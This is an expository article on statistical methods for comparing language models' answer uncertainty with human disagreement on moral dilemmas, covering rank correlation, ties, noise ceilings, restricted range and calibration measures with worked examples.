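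Partial refusals affect the score too. Suppose the question is whether to force a sick sister to take her medicine. If a model's replies are all "respect her wishes" on five forms and all refusals on the sixth, the average probability of respecting her wishes is 0.92 and the entropy is 0.41 bits, which indicates moderate uncertainty. If one of the 60 replies changed, so that the sixth form had nine refusals and one "respect her wishes", only the valid answer would count for that form. The entropy would then be zero, and the model would appear certain.

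Refusals probably had little effect on most of the averages in MoralChoice, because the researchers told models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot" and only a few models refused relatively often. Scoring refusals as 1 bit matters more for the correlation with human disagreement. If a model tends to refuse on the dilemmas that divide people most, this scoring will produce a positive correlation even if the model picks the same action every time it answers a given dilemma.

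*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* instead counts refusals as a third answer, so a model that always refuses has an entropy of zero. This is the lowest possible score, while the other study gives the same behaviour the highest. Huang recorded refusals separately and kept two dilemmas about animals out of the main analysis because some providers' models refused to answer them. Recording refusals separately seems safest, because a researcher can then report how often each model refused and check whether the correlation changes when she leaves out the dilemmas that models refused to answer.

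### When every answer is the same

Sampling can also miss uncertainty that is present in the model's probabilities. If a model chooses "refuse" with a probability of 0.99, the chance that 60 independent answers are all "refuse" is

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

The estimated entropy will therefore be zero more than half the time, although the true value is 0.08 bits. If one answer differs, the estimate is 0.12 bits, the smallest nonzero value possible with 60 answers. A model with a probability of 0.999 gives 60 identical answers 94% of the time, so sampling usually doesn't distinguish these two cases.

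Many recent models may be at or near this floor. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the entropy of six answers to each scenario, measured in nats, with a maximum of 1.10. The mean was 0.0106 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.0119 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.0124 for GPT-4o and 0.0207 for o3.

Very few scenarios raise these averages above zero. When one answer in six differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.45 nats, the highest value in the study for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's mean of 0.0124 would result if four of the 145 scenarios had this entropy and the other 141 had zero. With so many scenarios tied, entropy could hardly correlate with any other measure.

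The researchers began with 300 scenarios and discarded every one on which any model changed its position after a paraphrase. The means cover only the remaining 145, so they probably leave out many of the scenarios on which the models were least certain. The set also included some scenarios with an obvious answer. The results therefore don't show that entropies this low are typical of contested dilemmas. They also can't be compared directly with the 0.7 bits in MoralChoice, a figure that includes variation between question forms.

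Taking more samples makes rare answers easier to detect, but the number needed rises quickly as the answers get rarer. A researcher needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "help" from a model that gives that answer 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if the model gives it 0.1% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes rare answers even rarer. Where token probabilities are available, researchers can read them directly instead of estimating them from samples. With two one-token answers, exact probabilities rank the dilemmas by uncertainty in the same order at any temperature above zero.

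### Asking for a number

A researcher can also ask the model for numerical ratings. Huang had models rate the acceptability of each action and its alternative on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Each rating came from a new conversation, and the question had 24 versions that differed in wording and in the direction of the scale. Subtracting one average rating from the other gives the preference $\theta$ in the formula above.

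These ratings were fairly stable. They typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, on a scale from -1 to 1, while some biases in the yes-or-no answers came close to the maximum of 1. Ratings can also distinguish dilemmas on which the model always makes the same choice. If it chooses "refuse" 60 times out of 60 on two dilemmas, but the two actions' ratings differ by 0.1 on one and 0.9 on the other, the first is the closer call. The difference isn't a probability, though, and a small one can mean either that both actions seem fine or that both seem terrible.

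Asking a model for a probability requires more care, because the wording of the prompt determines what the number means. "How likely are you to recommend refusal?" elicits a prediction of the model's own answers, "How confident are you that refusal is right?" elicits its confidence in a moral judgment, and "What percentage of people would refuse?" elicits an estimate about a population. A model could answer the last question with 55% and still recommend refusal every time. If such estimates tracked human disagreement over many dilemmas, they would show that the model can predict which dilemmas divide people, even if it always gave the same recommendation on each one.

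Stated numbers also need checking against the model's behaviour. If a model gives its chance of recommending refusal as 70% but recommends it 60 times out of 60, the number describes its behaviour poorly. If it mostly gives round figures such as 70% or 80%, many dilemmas will have the same stated number. Because that number is generated text, it can change from one sample to the next or with the wording of the question, so one reply isn't enough.

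### The choice and the text around it

When a forced-choice prompt allows only "A" or "B", a model can't add that reasonable people disagree, so we can't infer from its reply whether it would say so to a user.

Huang also let models answer in their own words. A second model sorted each reply by the action the first model chose, with a separate category for replies without a clear commitment. Two sorting models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The resulting preferences closely matched the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. This seems to be a reliable way to extract a decision from ordinary text.

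But sorting replies by decision discards the rest of their content, so "People are deeply divided on this, but I would refuse" counts the same as "Refuse". To capture the difference, a researcher would have to separately measure the share of replies that mention disagreement or doubt, and could then test whether that share is higher for dilemmas that divide people more.

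## Comparing the two by rank correlation

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the dilemmas' ranks by human entropy and their ranks by output entropy. If no dilemmas tie, the calculation simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between dilemma $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of dilemmas.

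The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed an alternative, tau, in 1938. It takes every possible pair of dilemmas and checks whether the one that divides people more is also the one on which the model's answers vary more. If the two rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$ pairs, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is easier to explain than rho. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means that the two rankings put 60% of pairs in the same order and 40% in the opposite order. For weak and moderate correlations, tau is usually about two-thirds the size of rho on the same data, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

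### A worked example

Suppose people and a model answer six dilemmas, each with two possible answers. The table gives the share of people who chose the first answer and the share of the model's replies that gave it. Rank 1 marks the highest entropy.

| Dilemma | People | Model | Human entropy | Output entropy | Human rank | Model rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1 | 4 | -3 | 9 |
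| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 3 | 6 | -3 | 9 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{6 \times 35} = 0.09$$

The two rankings are nearly unrelated. Dilemma A splits people evenly, but the model gives the same answer 95% of the time. The model's answers vary most on D, where four people in five agree. Tau is also close to zero, at 0.07, because the rankings put 8 of the 15 pairs of dilemmas in the same order and 7 in the opposite order.

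The model's shares match the human shares exactly on E and F, but each dilemma ranks differently in the model's ordering than in the human one. A dilemma's rank depends on all the others in the set, so rho doesn't measure how well the model did on any one of them.

### Why ranks

Rank correlation suits this comparison better than Pearson's correlation of the raw entropies, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. There is little reason to expect a straight line here, because human entropies in a typical set spread over most of the scale from 0 to 1 bit, while many models' entropies are near zero with a few exceptions. Suppose a model's entropies on A to F were 0.90, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. These are in the same order as the human entropies, so rho is 1, but Pearson's correlation is only 0.47 because one large value dominates the calculation.

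Ranks also stay the same whichever base of logarithm the researcher uses, but they discard the size of the gaps. Dilemmas A and B differ by 0.03 bits of human entropy and dilemmas D and E by 0.25, yet each pair is one rank apart. A sample of thirty respondents can easily put A and B in the wrong order, and the resulting mismatch lowers a model's rho as much as swapping D and E would. Reporting Pearson's correlation alongside rho is an easy check. If the two differ greatly, a scatter plot of the entropies will usually show why.

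### Ties

Dilemmas with equal entropy share the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose that in 60 replies per dilemma, a model's answers vary only on A, and it repeats a single answer on each of the other five. A gets rank 1, and the others share ranks 2 to 6, so each gets rank 4. The short formula doesn't work with ties (here it gives 0.71), so the researcher has to compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is 0.65. Standard software does this automatically.

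Here the model singled out exactly the dilemma that divides people most, and rho is still well below 1. If the human ranking has no ties and the model's has groups of $t_1, t_2, \dots$ tied dilemmas, the highest possible value is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_j (t_j^3 - t_j)}{n^3 - n}}$$

A few small groups of ties hardly affect rho, but a large group tied at zero lowers the maximum it can reach. If a model's answers never vary on 180 of 200 dilemmas, rho can't exceed about 0.52, even if the other 20 are the most contested and the model ranks them in the right order. If only four of 145 scenarios had an entropy above zero, as could be true of GPT-4o in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the maximum would be 0.28.

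With so many ties, rho also depends on very few answers. If the model in the six-dilemma example had wavered on F instead of A, rho would have been -0.65 instead of 0.65. If it had never wavered, all six ranks would be equal and rho would be undefined, because the calculation would divide by zero. A researcher who averages rho over several models shouldn't drop such a model without reporting it, because its lack of variation is also a result.

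Kendall's tau has a version for ties, tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ is the number tied in the human ranking, and $n_2$ is the number tied in the model's ranking. When the model is uncertain only about A, tau-b is $5/\sqrt{15 \times 5}$, or about 0.58.

Breaking ties by the order of the data file is a mistake that can go unnoticed. If the file lists the dilemmas from most to least contested, the five tied dilemmas are ranked in the same order as in the human data, and rho becomes 1.

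### What a perfect rho can hide

Suppose people's answers to dilemmas A to F stay the same, but a second model gives the first answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. Its output entropy falls at every step from A to F, as human entropy does, so rho is 1. But its mean entropy is 0.28 bits, compared with 0.71 for people. On A, which splits people evenly, the model varies only as much as people do on E, where 90% of them agree.

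A third model gives the first answer with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, each equal to one minus the share of humans who chose that answer. Since entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely, the model's six entropies equal the human ones, and rho is again 1. Yet the model's more likely answer differs from the human majority's on all five dilemmas that have a majority.

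| | Rho | Mean output entropy (people: 0.71) | Sides with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.09 | 0.44 | 5 of 5 |
| Second model | 1.00 | 0.28 | 5 of 5 |
| Third model | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 of 5 |

The first model has by far the lowest rho, though many people would probably prefer its advice to the third model's. Detecting these differences requires other measures, such as the distance between the two distributions.

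### Measurement error and the noise ceiling

A low rho is also ambiguous, because it can come from the data rather than the model's moral judgement. The most common reason is measurement error. Random errors in the entropies don't create a relationship between the two measures, but they add spread to each. Since a correlation is the shared variation divided by the total spread, more noise lowers it.

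Spearman also worked out the size of the effect, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, apply his formula to psychological tests. In the terms used here, it is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

where $R_h$ is the reliability of the human entropies, which split halves of the respondents can estimate, and $R_m$ is the reliability of the output entropies. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The expected result is

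$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

Because the data are noisy, even a model whose true ranking matched the human one perfectly would reach a rho of only about 0.55. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, $\sqrt{R_h R_m}$. An observed rho of 0.27 is about half of this ceiling, so it indicates a stronger relationship than it would on a scale that ends at 1.

The same loss appears in real data. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* describes a test in which researchers took psychological measures with plenty of data and kept only a random part, enough for a chosen level of reliability. They repeated this 1,000 times. At low reliability, the correlations between measures were too low on average. However, *A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect. Raising both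 reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.8 would lift the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.8, but then raising the human reliability to 0.9 would lift it only to 0.85.

Which variation counts as error in the model's entropies depends on the research question. If the researcher reads exact token probabilities for one fixed prompt, the entropies have no sampling error, so $R_m$ is 1 and the ceiling in the example rises to 0.71. But she probably wants to know about the dilemmas, not one wording of them. If so, she can estimate $R_m$ by the split-half method too, dividing the question forms instead of the respondents.

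Another model's score can also show that the ceiling is fairly high. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and output entropies on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with the emotions it expressed. Rho was between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general-purpose models. A much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, so the human data must allow a correlation of about that size. Noise from having so few labels per comment therefore can't fully explain the low values. This argument fails if some of the 2,000 comments were also in the small model's training data, because it could then have learned the noise in those particular labels.

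### Correcting for noise

Dividing the observed correlation by the noise ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. In the example, 0.27 divided by 0.55 is roughly 0.5. This correction can change a conclusion considerably. Hedge and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.52 between two tests of people's ability to hold back a response, which rose to 0.90 after correction.

Corrected correlations can be inaccurate, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies any error in that number. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. A correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate like 1.72 only shows that the data were too noisy for the correction.

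The interval around a corrected correlation is also often too narrow. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the standard interval treats the reliabilities as known exactly, although they are estimates too. In one example, the observed correlation is 0.6, both reliabilities are 0.5, and each estimate comes from 100 people. The corrected value would be 1.2. The standard method gives an interval from 0.95 to 1, while Moss's method, which includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities, gives one that starts at 0.84.

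Moss's own formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and he warns against using it when they cluster at one end of the scale, as output entropies often do at zero. He notes that researchers with the raw data can use a *bootstrap* instead. They draw cases at random from the original set, with replacement, recompute the result, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The bootstrap seems better for entropies, provided that each round recomputes the reliabilities as well as the correlation.

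It is safest to report the observed rho next to the noise ceiling and treat the corrected value as a rough guide. The ceiling is approximate because Spearman's formula assumes the error is the same size for every dilemma, but the error in an entropy estimate depends on how evenly people split.

### Restricted range

A researcher who wants to study hard cases may reasonably leave out every dilemma that has an obvious answer, but this tends to lower rho. Suppose people's shares on six dilemmas are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55, and a model's shares are 0.55, 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The model's shares are never more than 5 percentage points from the human ones and have the same spread, but rho is -1 because their order is reversed.

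Real sets are less extreme, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. If a researcher selects dilemmas by human entropy, and this reduces the standard deviation of human entropy to a fraction $u$ of its earlier value, a correlation of $r$ becomes approximately

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

The formula strictly applies only to Pearson's correlation, and it assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 over a varied set in which human entropies have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, about as in the worked example. If the contested dilemmas have a standard deviation of only 0.1 bits, then $u$ is one-third, and the correlation among them is 0.24, even though the model's answers to them haven't changed.

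Measurement error then does more damage, because a narrower range also lowers reliability:

$$R = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

When 30 respondents split 70/30 on a dilemma, the entropy of their answers has a sampling error of about 0.1 bits. If that is typical, the reliability of these entropies is 0.90 in the varied set and 0.50 among the contested dilemmas. Even with exact output entropies, the researcher should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.57 in the varied set and 0.17 among the contested dilemmas.

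Hedge and colleagues found this problem in some of the best-established experiments in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Nearly everyone shows the effect, and to a similar degree, which makes it easy to replicate. Over three studies, the researchers gave people seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart, and the measures had an average reliability of about 0.45. They conclude that the tasks are sound, but that people differ too little on them for a test to rank people consistently. A set of contested dilemmas can have the same weakness, since a study may clearly show that all of them divide people but not which divides people most.

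*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) gives an example that uses ratings instead of entropies. People and models rated a person's possible motives in four versions of a story, where the person reported wrongdoing internally, externally, publicly or not at all. In a sample of 125 people, the average rating for duty ranged from 2.37 to 5.62 across the four versions, while the average for concern for others ranged only from 2.80 to 3.53. The study describes its human–model correlations for duty as precise, but the intervals for the concern-for-others correlations covered most of the possible range. This is probably largely because the four averages for concern for others are so close together that small errors can reorder them.

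A low rho among contested dilemmas may still accurately show whether the model's answers vary more on a 50/50 dilemma than on a 65/35 one. But it can't be compared with a rho from a set that also includes easy questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian.

### Too few dilemmas

The dilemmas in a study are a sample of those the researcher might have used, and another sample would give a different rho. An approximate 95% interval is

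$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The functions tanh and artanh stretch the scale near -1 and 1, so that the interval never goes past them. For an observed rho of 0.2, the intervals are:

| Dilemmas | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | -0.27 to 0.59 |
| 38 | -0.13 to 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| 680 | 0.13 to 0.27 |

With 20 dilemmas, a rho of 0.2 could reflect anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. With 680, the size of the high-ambiguity set in MoralChoice, the same rho indicates a relationship that is clearly positive but weak. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a wider interval, replacing the 1 in $1/(n-3)$ under the square root with $1 + \rho^2/2$. This makes almost no difference at a rho of 0.2 but widens the interval by about 15%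 (on the stretched scale) at 0.8.

These intervals also assume that the dilemmas are independent. If 680 scenarios include 30 versions of a story about lying to a friend, the way a model responds to that story will affect its results on all 30, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives.

A large number of respondents doesn't make up for a small number of questions. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) used 38 Pew survey questions, each with at least 5,079 answers, so the sampling error in the human shares was at most about 0.7 percentage points. This is a separate paper from the one that measured choice entropy with ten models. It correlated human entropy with eight measures of model uncertainty and treated correlations of at least 0.3 in either direction as significant. But with 38 questions, the 95% confidence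 interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from -0.02 to 0.57. If the true correlation were zero, a result at least that far from zero would still occur about 7% of the time in any one comparison, and the study made many comparisons. A single correlation just above the cut-off is therefore weak evidence, although a measure that passes it for most models is more convincing.

A study needs more dilemmas to detect a correlation when its measurements are noisy. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study needs 84 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 if both measures are perfectly reliable, but 239 if both have a reliability of 0.6. The same calculation applies when the cases are dilemmas instead of people.

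With very large sets, even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant. For GPT-5.4-mini, Inoshita and colleagues report a rho of 0.23, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.27. If there were no relationship, the probability of a result this strong would be below one in ten billion. They still consider the correspondence much too weak for the models' variation to substitute for human disagreement. The intervals for their four general-purpose models all overlap, so the study gives little reason to rank those models.

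A bootstrap that resamples dilemmas shows how much the result depends on the choice of dilemmas, while one that resamples respondents shows only how precisely the study measured the dilemmas it used. The whistleblowing study resampled respondents within each of its four versions of the story. Its correlation for duty is precise for those versions, but four are too few to show whether the pattern would hold in others.

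### Mixing easy and hard dilemmas

Adding easy dilemmas widens the range of human disagreement and raises rho, so rho can be high even when the model ranks the hard dilemmas no better than chance. Suppose there are 100 easy dilemmas, on which nearly everyone agrees, and 100 hard ones, which divide people to varying degrees. A model's answers vary more on every hard dilemma than on any easy one, but its ranking within each group is random. Rho is then about 0.75 over all 200 dilemmas but about zero among the 100 hard ones.

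The rank correlation of 0.75 shows only that the model is more uncertain about hard dilemmas than easy ones. A model that was equally uncertain about the pedestrian and the dying parent would be worse, but the correlation is not evidence that the model's answers reflect how deeply a hard question divides people.

Even a much cruder distinction between hard and easy dilemmas can produce a moderate rho. If 70% of the hard dilemmas and 30% of the easy ones fall in the upper half of the model's uncertainty ranking, and the order is otherwise random, rho is still about 0.30. Rho could even be positive overall but negative within each group.

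The proportions in a dataset therefore affect its rho. In the emotion dataset that Inoshita and colleagues used, all the labellers agreed on 13.6% of the comments and no two of them shared a label on 6.3%. To get enough comments of each kind, the researchers made each group a quarter of their sample. That was reasonable for comparing the groups, but it gives the sample many more extreme cases than a random one would have, which probably raises rho. They don't report rho within the groups, so it is unclear how much of the 0.20 to 0.24 comes from telling the extremes apart. The number of labellers may also affect rho. If each person picks one emotion and nobody agrees, three labellers produce an entropy of 1.58 bits and five produce 2.32, so the ranking of the most contested comments partly reflects how many people labelled them.

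The remedy is to rank the dilemmas within each group and compute a separate rho for each group. It's best to define the groups by something other than the human answers, such as topic or an expert's prior judgement of difficulty. Grouping by human entropy restricts the range of entropy within each group, so a low rho there is partly a result of the grouping. However the groups are defined, each within-group rho is based on fewer dilemmas than the overall rho and usually has a lower noise ceiling, so it needs its own confidence interval and ceiling.

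### What to report alongside rho

Consider two imaginary studies that both find a rho of 0.20.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 60 hard | 340 easy, 340 hard |
| Rho | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval | -0.06 to 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Rho within the hard dilemmas | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Mean human entropy | 0.93 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Mean output entropy | 0.58 bits | 0.05 bits |
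| Model's usual answer matches the majority | 61% | 94% |

In Study 1, the model's uncertainty may track human disagreement quite well. The rank correlation is more than half the maximum that such noisy data allow, but with only 60 dilemmas, the true value could also be zero. Collecting more answers to each dilemma would raise that maximum, and adding more hard dilemmas would narrow the range of plausible values. The model's answers vary a good deal, though less than people's do, and it often gives the minority answer.

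More data would do little to change the conclusion of Study 2, because the interval is narrow and rho is far below the ceiling. Almost all of the correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard dilemmas. Among the 340 hard ones, the 95% interval runs from about -0.09 to 0.13, which rules out all but a very weak relationship unless the ceiling within that group is very low. The model nearly always gives the majority's answer and rarely changes it.

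## What calibration means when people disagree

The imaginary model in Study 2 gives the majority's answer on 94% of the dilemmas and almost never varies its answer. Whether it is overconfident depends on what its probabilities should match. Suppose it gives its usual answer a probability of 0.99 on every dilemma. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the model is 99% confident and right 94% of the time, which is a small error. But people's answers in that study had a mean entropy of 0.60 bits, roughly that of an 85/15 split, so the model's probabilities are much further from the shares of people who gave each answer. Neither comparison shows how confident anyone should be that the majority is right.

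*Calibration* is a match between probabilities and some standard. For moral dilemmas, the standard could be the correct answers, the share of people who choose each answer, or the degree of confidence that the available reasons justify.

### Calibration to correct answers

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For AI models, the usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the model's likeliest answer. For each bin $B_m$, she finds the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

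$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. It gives another 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

The calculation requires a correct answer to every question. Anyone can check whether it rained, but people disagree about whether the child should help the dying parent. In such cases, researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct.

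Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show what goes wrong. They imagine an "oracle" that reports exactly the share of people who chose each answer. On the dying parent, it would give "refuse" a probability of 0.55. Its likeliest answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on this dilemma is only 55%. Because its confidence is never higher than its accuracy, the gaps simply add up:

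$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}} = 1 - \text{average majority share}$$

So the oracle scores worse when people disagree more. It could reach zero error only by assigning 100% probability to the majority's answer every time, which would misrepresent what people think.

Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether the first made the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. When the first sentence described an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the second said she was sewing, the votes split 35, 34 and 31. On one part of the dataset, the oracle had an error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained for the task, had an error of 0.14, although it matched the majority only 74% of the time.

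An error of 0.25 means that the average majority share was about 75%. This share is low because ChaosNLI uses only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The oracle would score better on a set with many easy questions, but as badly or worse on the contested dilemmas that matter here.

Reducing the answers to a majority vote causes the trouble, as a simulation in Leznik's (2026) *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* helps to show. The simulation used yes-or-no labels and set each one to the more probable answer. A model that gave the exact probabilities still had an error of about 0.115, whether there were 500 items or 10,000. If each label is instead drawn at random from the true probabilities, that model's error shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. For moral dilemmas, this would mean scoring the model against the answer of one randomly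 chosen person per dilemma. Expected calibration error then works as intended, but it measures how well the model predicts a random person's answer, which may be wrong.

Leznik proposes skipping the random draw and comparing the model's average probability in each bin with the average label, where a label could be the share of people who gave an answer. This removes some noise, but averaging within bins can still hide errors. If a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 on two dilemmas in the same bin, and the human shares are 0.5 and 0.9, both averages are 0.7 and the measured error is zero, even though the model is off by 20 percentage points on each dilemma.

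### Calibration to human answer shares

Baan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model's distribution over answers with people's on each question separately. A model is perfectly calibrated to people's answers if, for every question, it gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who choose it. Baan and colleagues propose three measures of how far a model falls short of this.

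The *entropy error* is output entropy minus human entropy. It is negative when the model's answers vary less than people's do. The *ranking score* is the fraction of questions on which the model puts all the answers in the same order of popularity as people do. The third measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities $q_k$ and the human shares $p_k$:

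$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With two answers, it equals the absolute difference between the model's probability for either answer and the share of people who chose that answer.

Suppose 90% of people answer "refuse" to some dilemma and 10% answer "help". Four models could compare with them as follows.

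| Model's probability of "refuse" | Entropy error (bits) | Same order as people | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00 | yes | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | no | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | -0.39 | yes | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | +0.50 | yes | 0.30 |

Total variation distance is the strictest of these measures because a model scores 0 only if it matches the share of people who gave each answer. The model that answers "help" 90% of the time has no entropy error, but it has the largest total variation distance from people's answers.

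A model can also improve greatly on one measure and hardly at all on another. Baan and colleagues applied *temperature scaling*, a common remedy for overconfidence that adjusts a model's probabilities on every question with a single temperature, chosen to reduce the calibration error. A temperature of 2 cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. The average total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the ranking score stayed at 0.62, because a temperature can't change the order of a model's answers. The researchers chose the temperature using the test questions themselves, to see the best the method could do, so even the small drop in distance may be overstated.

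A single temperature flattens the model's probabilities on every question, including those where people agree. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 on two dilemmas. All respondents choose that answer on the first, and 55% choose it on the second. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers both probabilities to about 0.81. The distance from the human share falls from 0.40 to 0.26 on the contested dilemma but rises from 0.05 to 0.19 on the unanimous one, so the average doesn't change. Scaling had a similar effect on RoBERTa. It left fewer questions with very large errors but also fewer with almost no error, and the model went from typically less uncertain than people to typically more uncertain.

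To find out how small the errors could realistically be, Baan and colleagues twice drew 20 of the 100 votes on each question and treated the vote shares in each sample as a model's predictions. The two samples had nearly the same pattern of errors, while RoBERTa's errors were often much larger, with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favors the human samples, because their 20 votes are also among the 100 used to score them, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference.

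Some researchers now train models to meet this standard. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method in which a model gives an answer and states its confidence. The closer that confidence is to the share of people who chose the answer, the higher the reward. If 70% of people choose an answer, the ideal reply is that answer with a stated confidence of 70%. A model that gave this reply every time would still have an output entropy of zero.

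Baan and colleagues caution that calibrating a model to the share of people who choose each answer requires many responses per question, and that shares pooled across groups may not represent any of those groups.

### A weaker requirement

The rank correlation between human and output entropies is a less demanding test than the other measures, except the ranking score, which tests something different. If a model's total variation distance is zero on every dilemma, its entropy error is also zero, and its entropies rank the dilemmas in the same order as the human entropies. But a model can have a rank correlation of 1 even if its answers vary far too little or favor the minority view.

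Moore and colleagues studied ten open models and found that choice entropy tracked human disagreement on survey questions especially well, although the models and people rarely agreed on the most popular answer or on the order of the others. This is good evidence that the models' uncertainty carries information about human disagreement, but it doesn't show that the models had learned what people think. Inoshita and colleagues sensibly report the distance between the model and human distributions as well as the entropy correlation.

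Among dilemmas that split people nearly evenly, rho can be low even when the model's probabilities are close to the human shares, so the weaker requirement isn't always easier to come close to. With exact probabilities for two answers, temperature scaling can't improve rho, even if it reduces the expected calibration error, because it can't change the order of the output entropies.

### Confidence about what is right

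A model could match the shares of human answers perfectly and still be more or less uncertain than it should be. Leznik gives the example of a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignant tumour, and suggests that the same calibration measure would suit both her confidence and the share of annotators who agree on a label. But the two can differ widely. If ten radiologists were each 70% confident that the tumour was malignant, they would all give the same diagnosis, and agreement would be 100%.

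A biopsy can later show which radiologists were right, but no similar test exists for the case of the dying parent. A person can still be more or less confident that helping would be wrong. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a *credence* and express it as a number from 0 to 1. A credence is rational if it fits the available evidence and arguments. This standard matters most for moral uncertainty but is also the hardest to test, because there is no list of correct credences to compare a model's with. A researcher can check only for certain failures, such as a credence that changes when she rewords the question or stays the same when she adds a morally important fact.

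Credences also don't translate directly into answers. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should take moral uncertainty into account when they act, much as they do with uncertainty about facts. When different moral views allow it, they favour weighting the stakes on each view by one's credence in it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that helping the parent would be wrong and 0.3 that refusing would be wrong, but refusing, if wrong, would be three times as serious. The weighted wrong is 0.7 for helping and 0.9 for refusing, so she should help every time she faces this choice. Her answers would have an entropy of zero even though she doubts that they're right.

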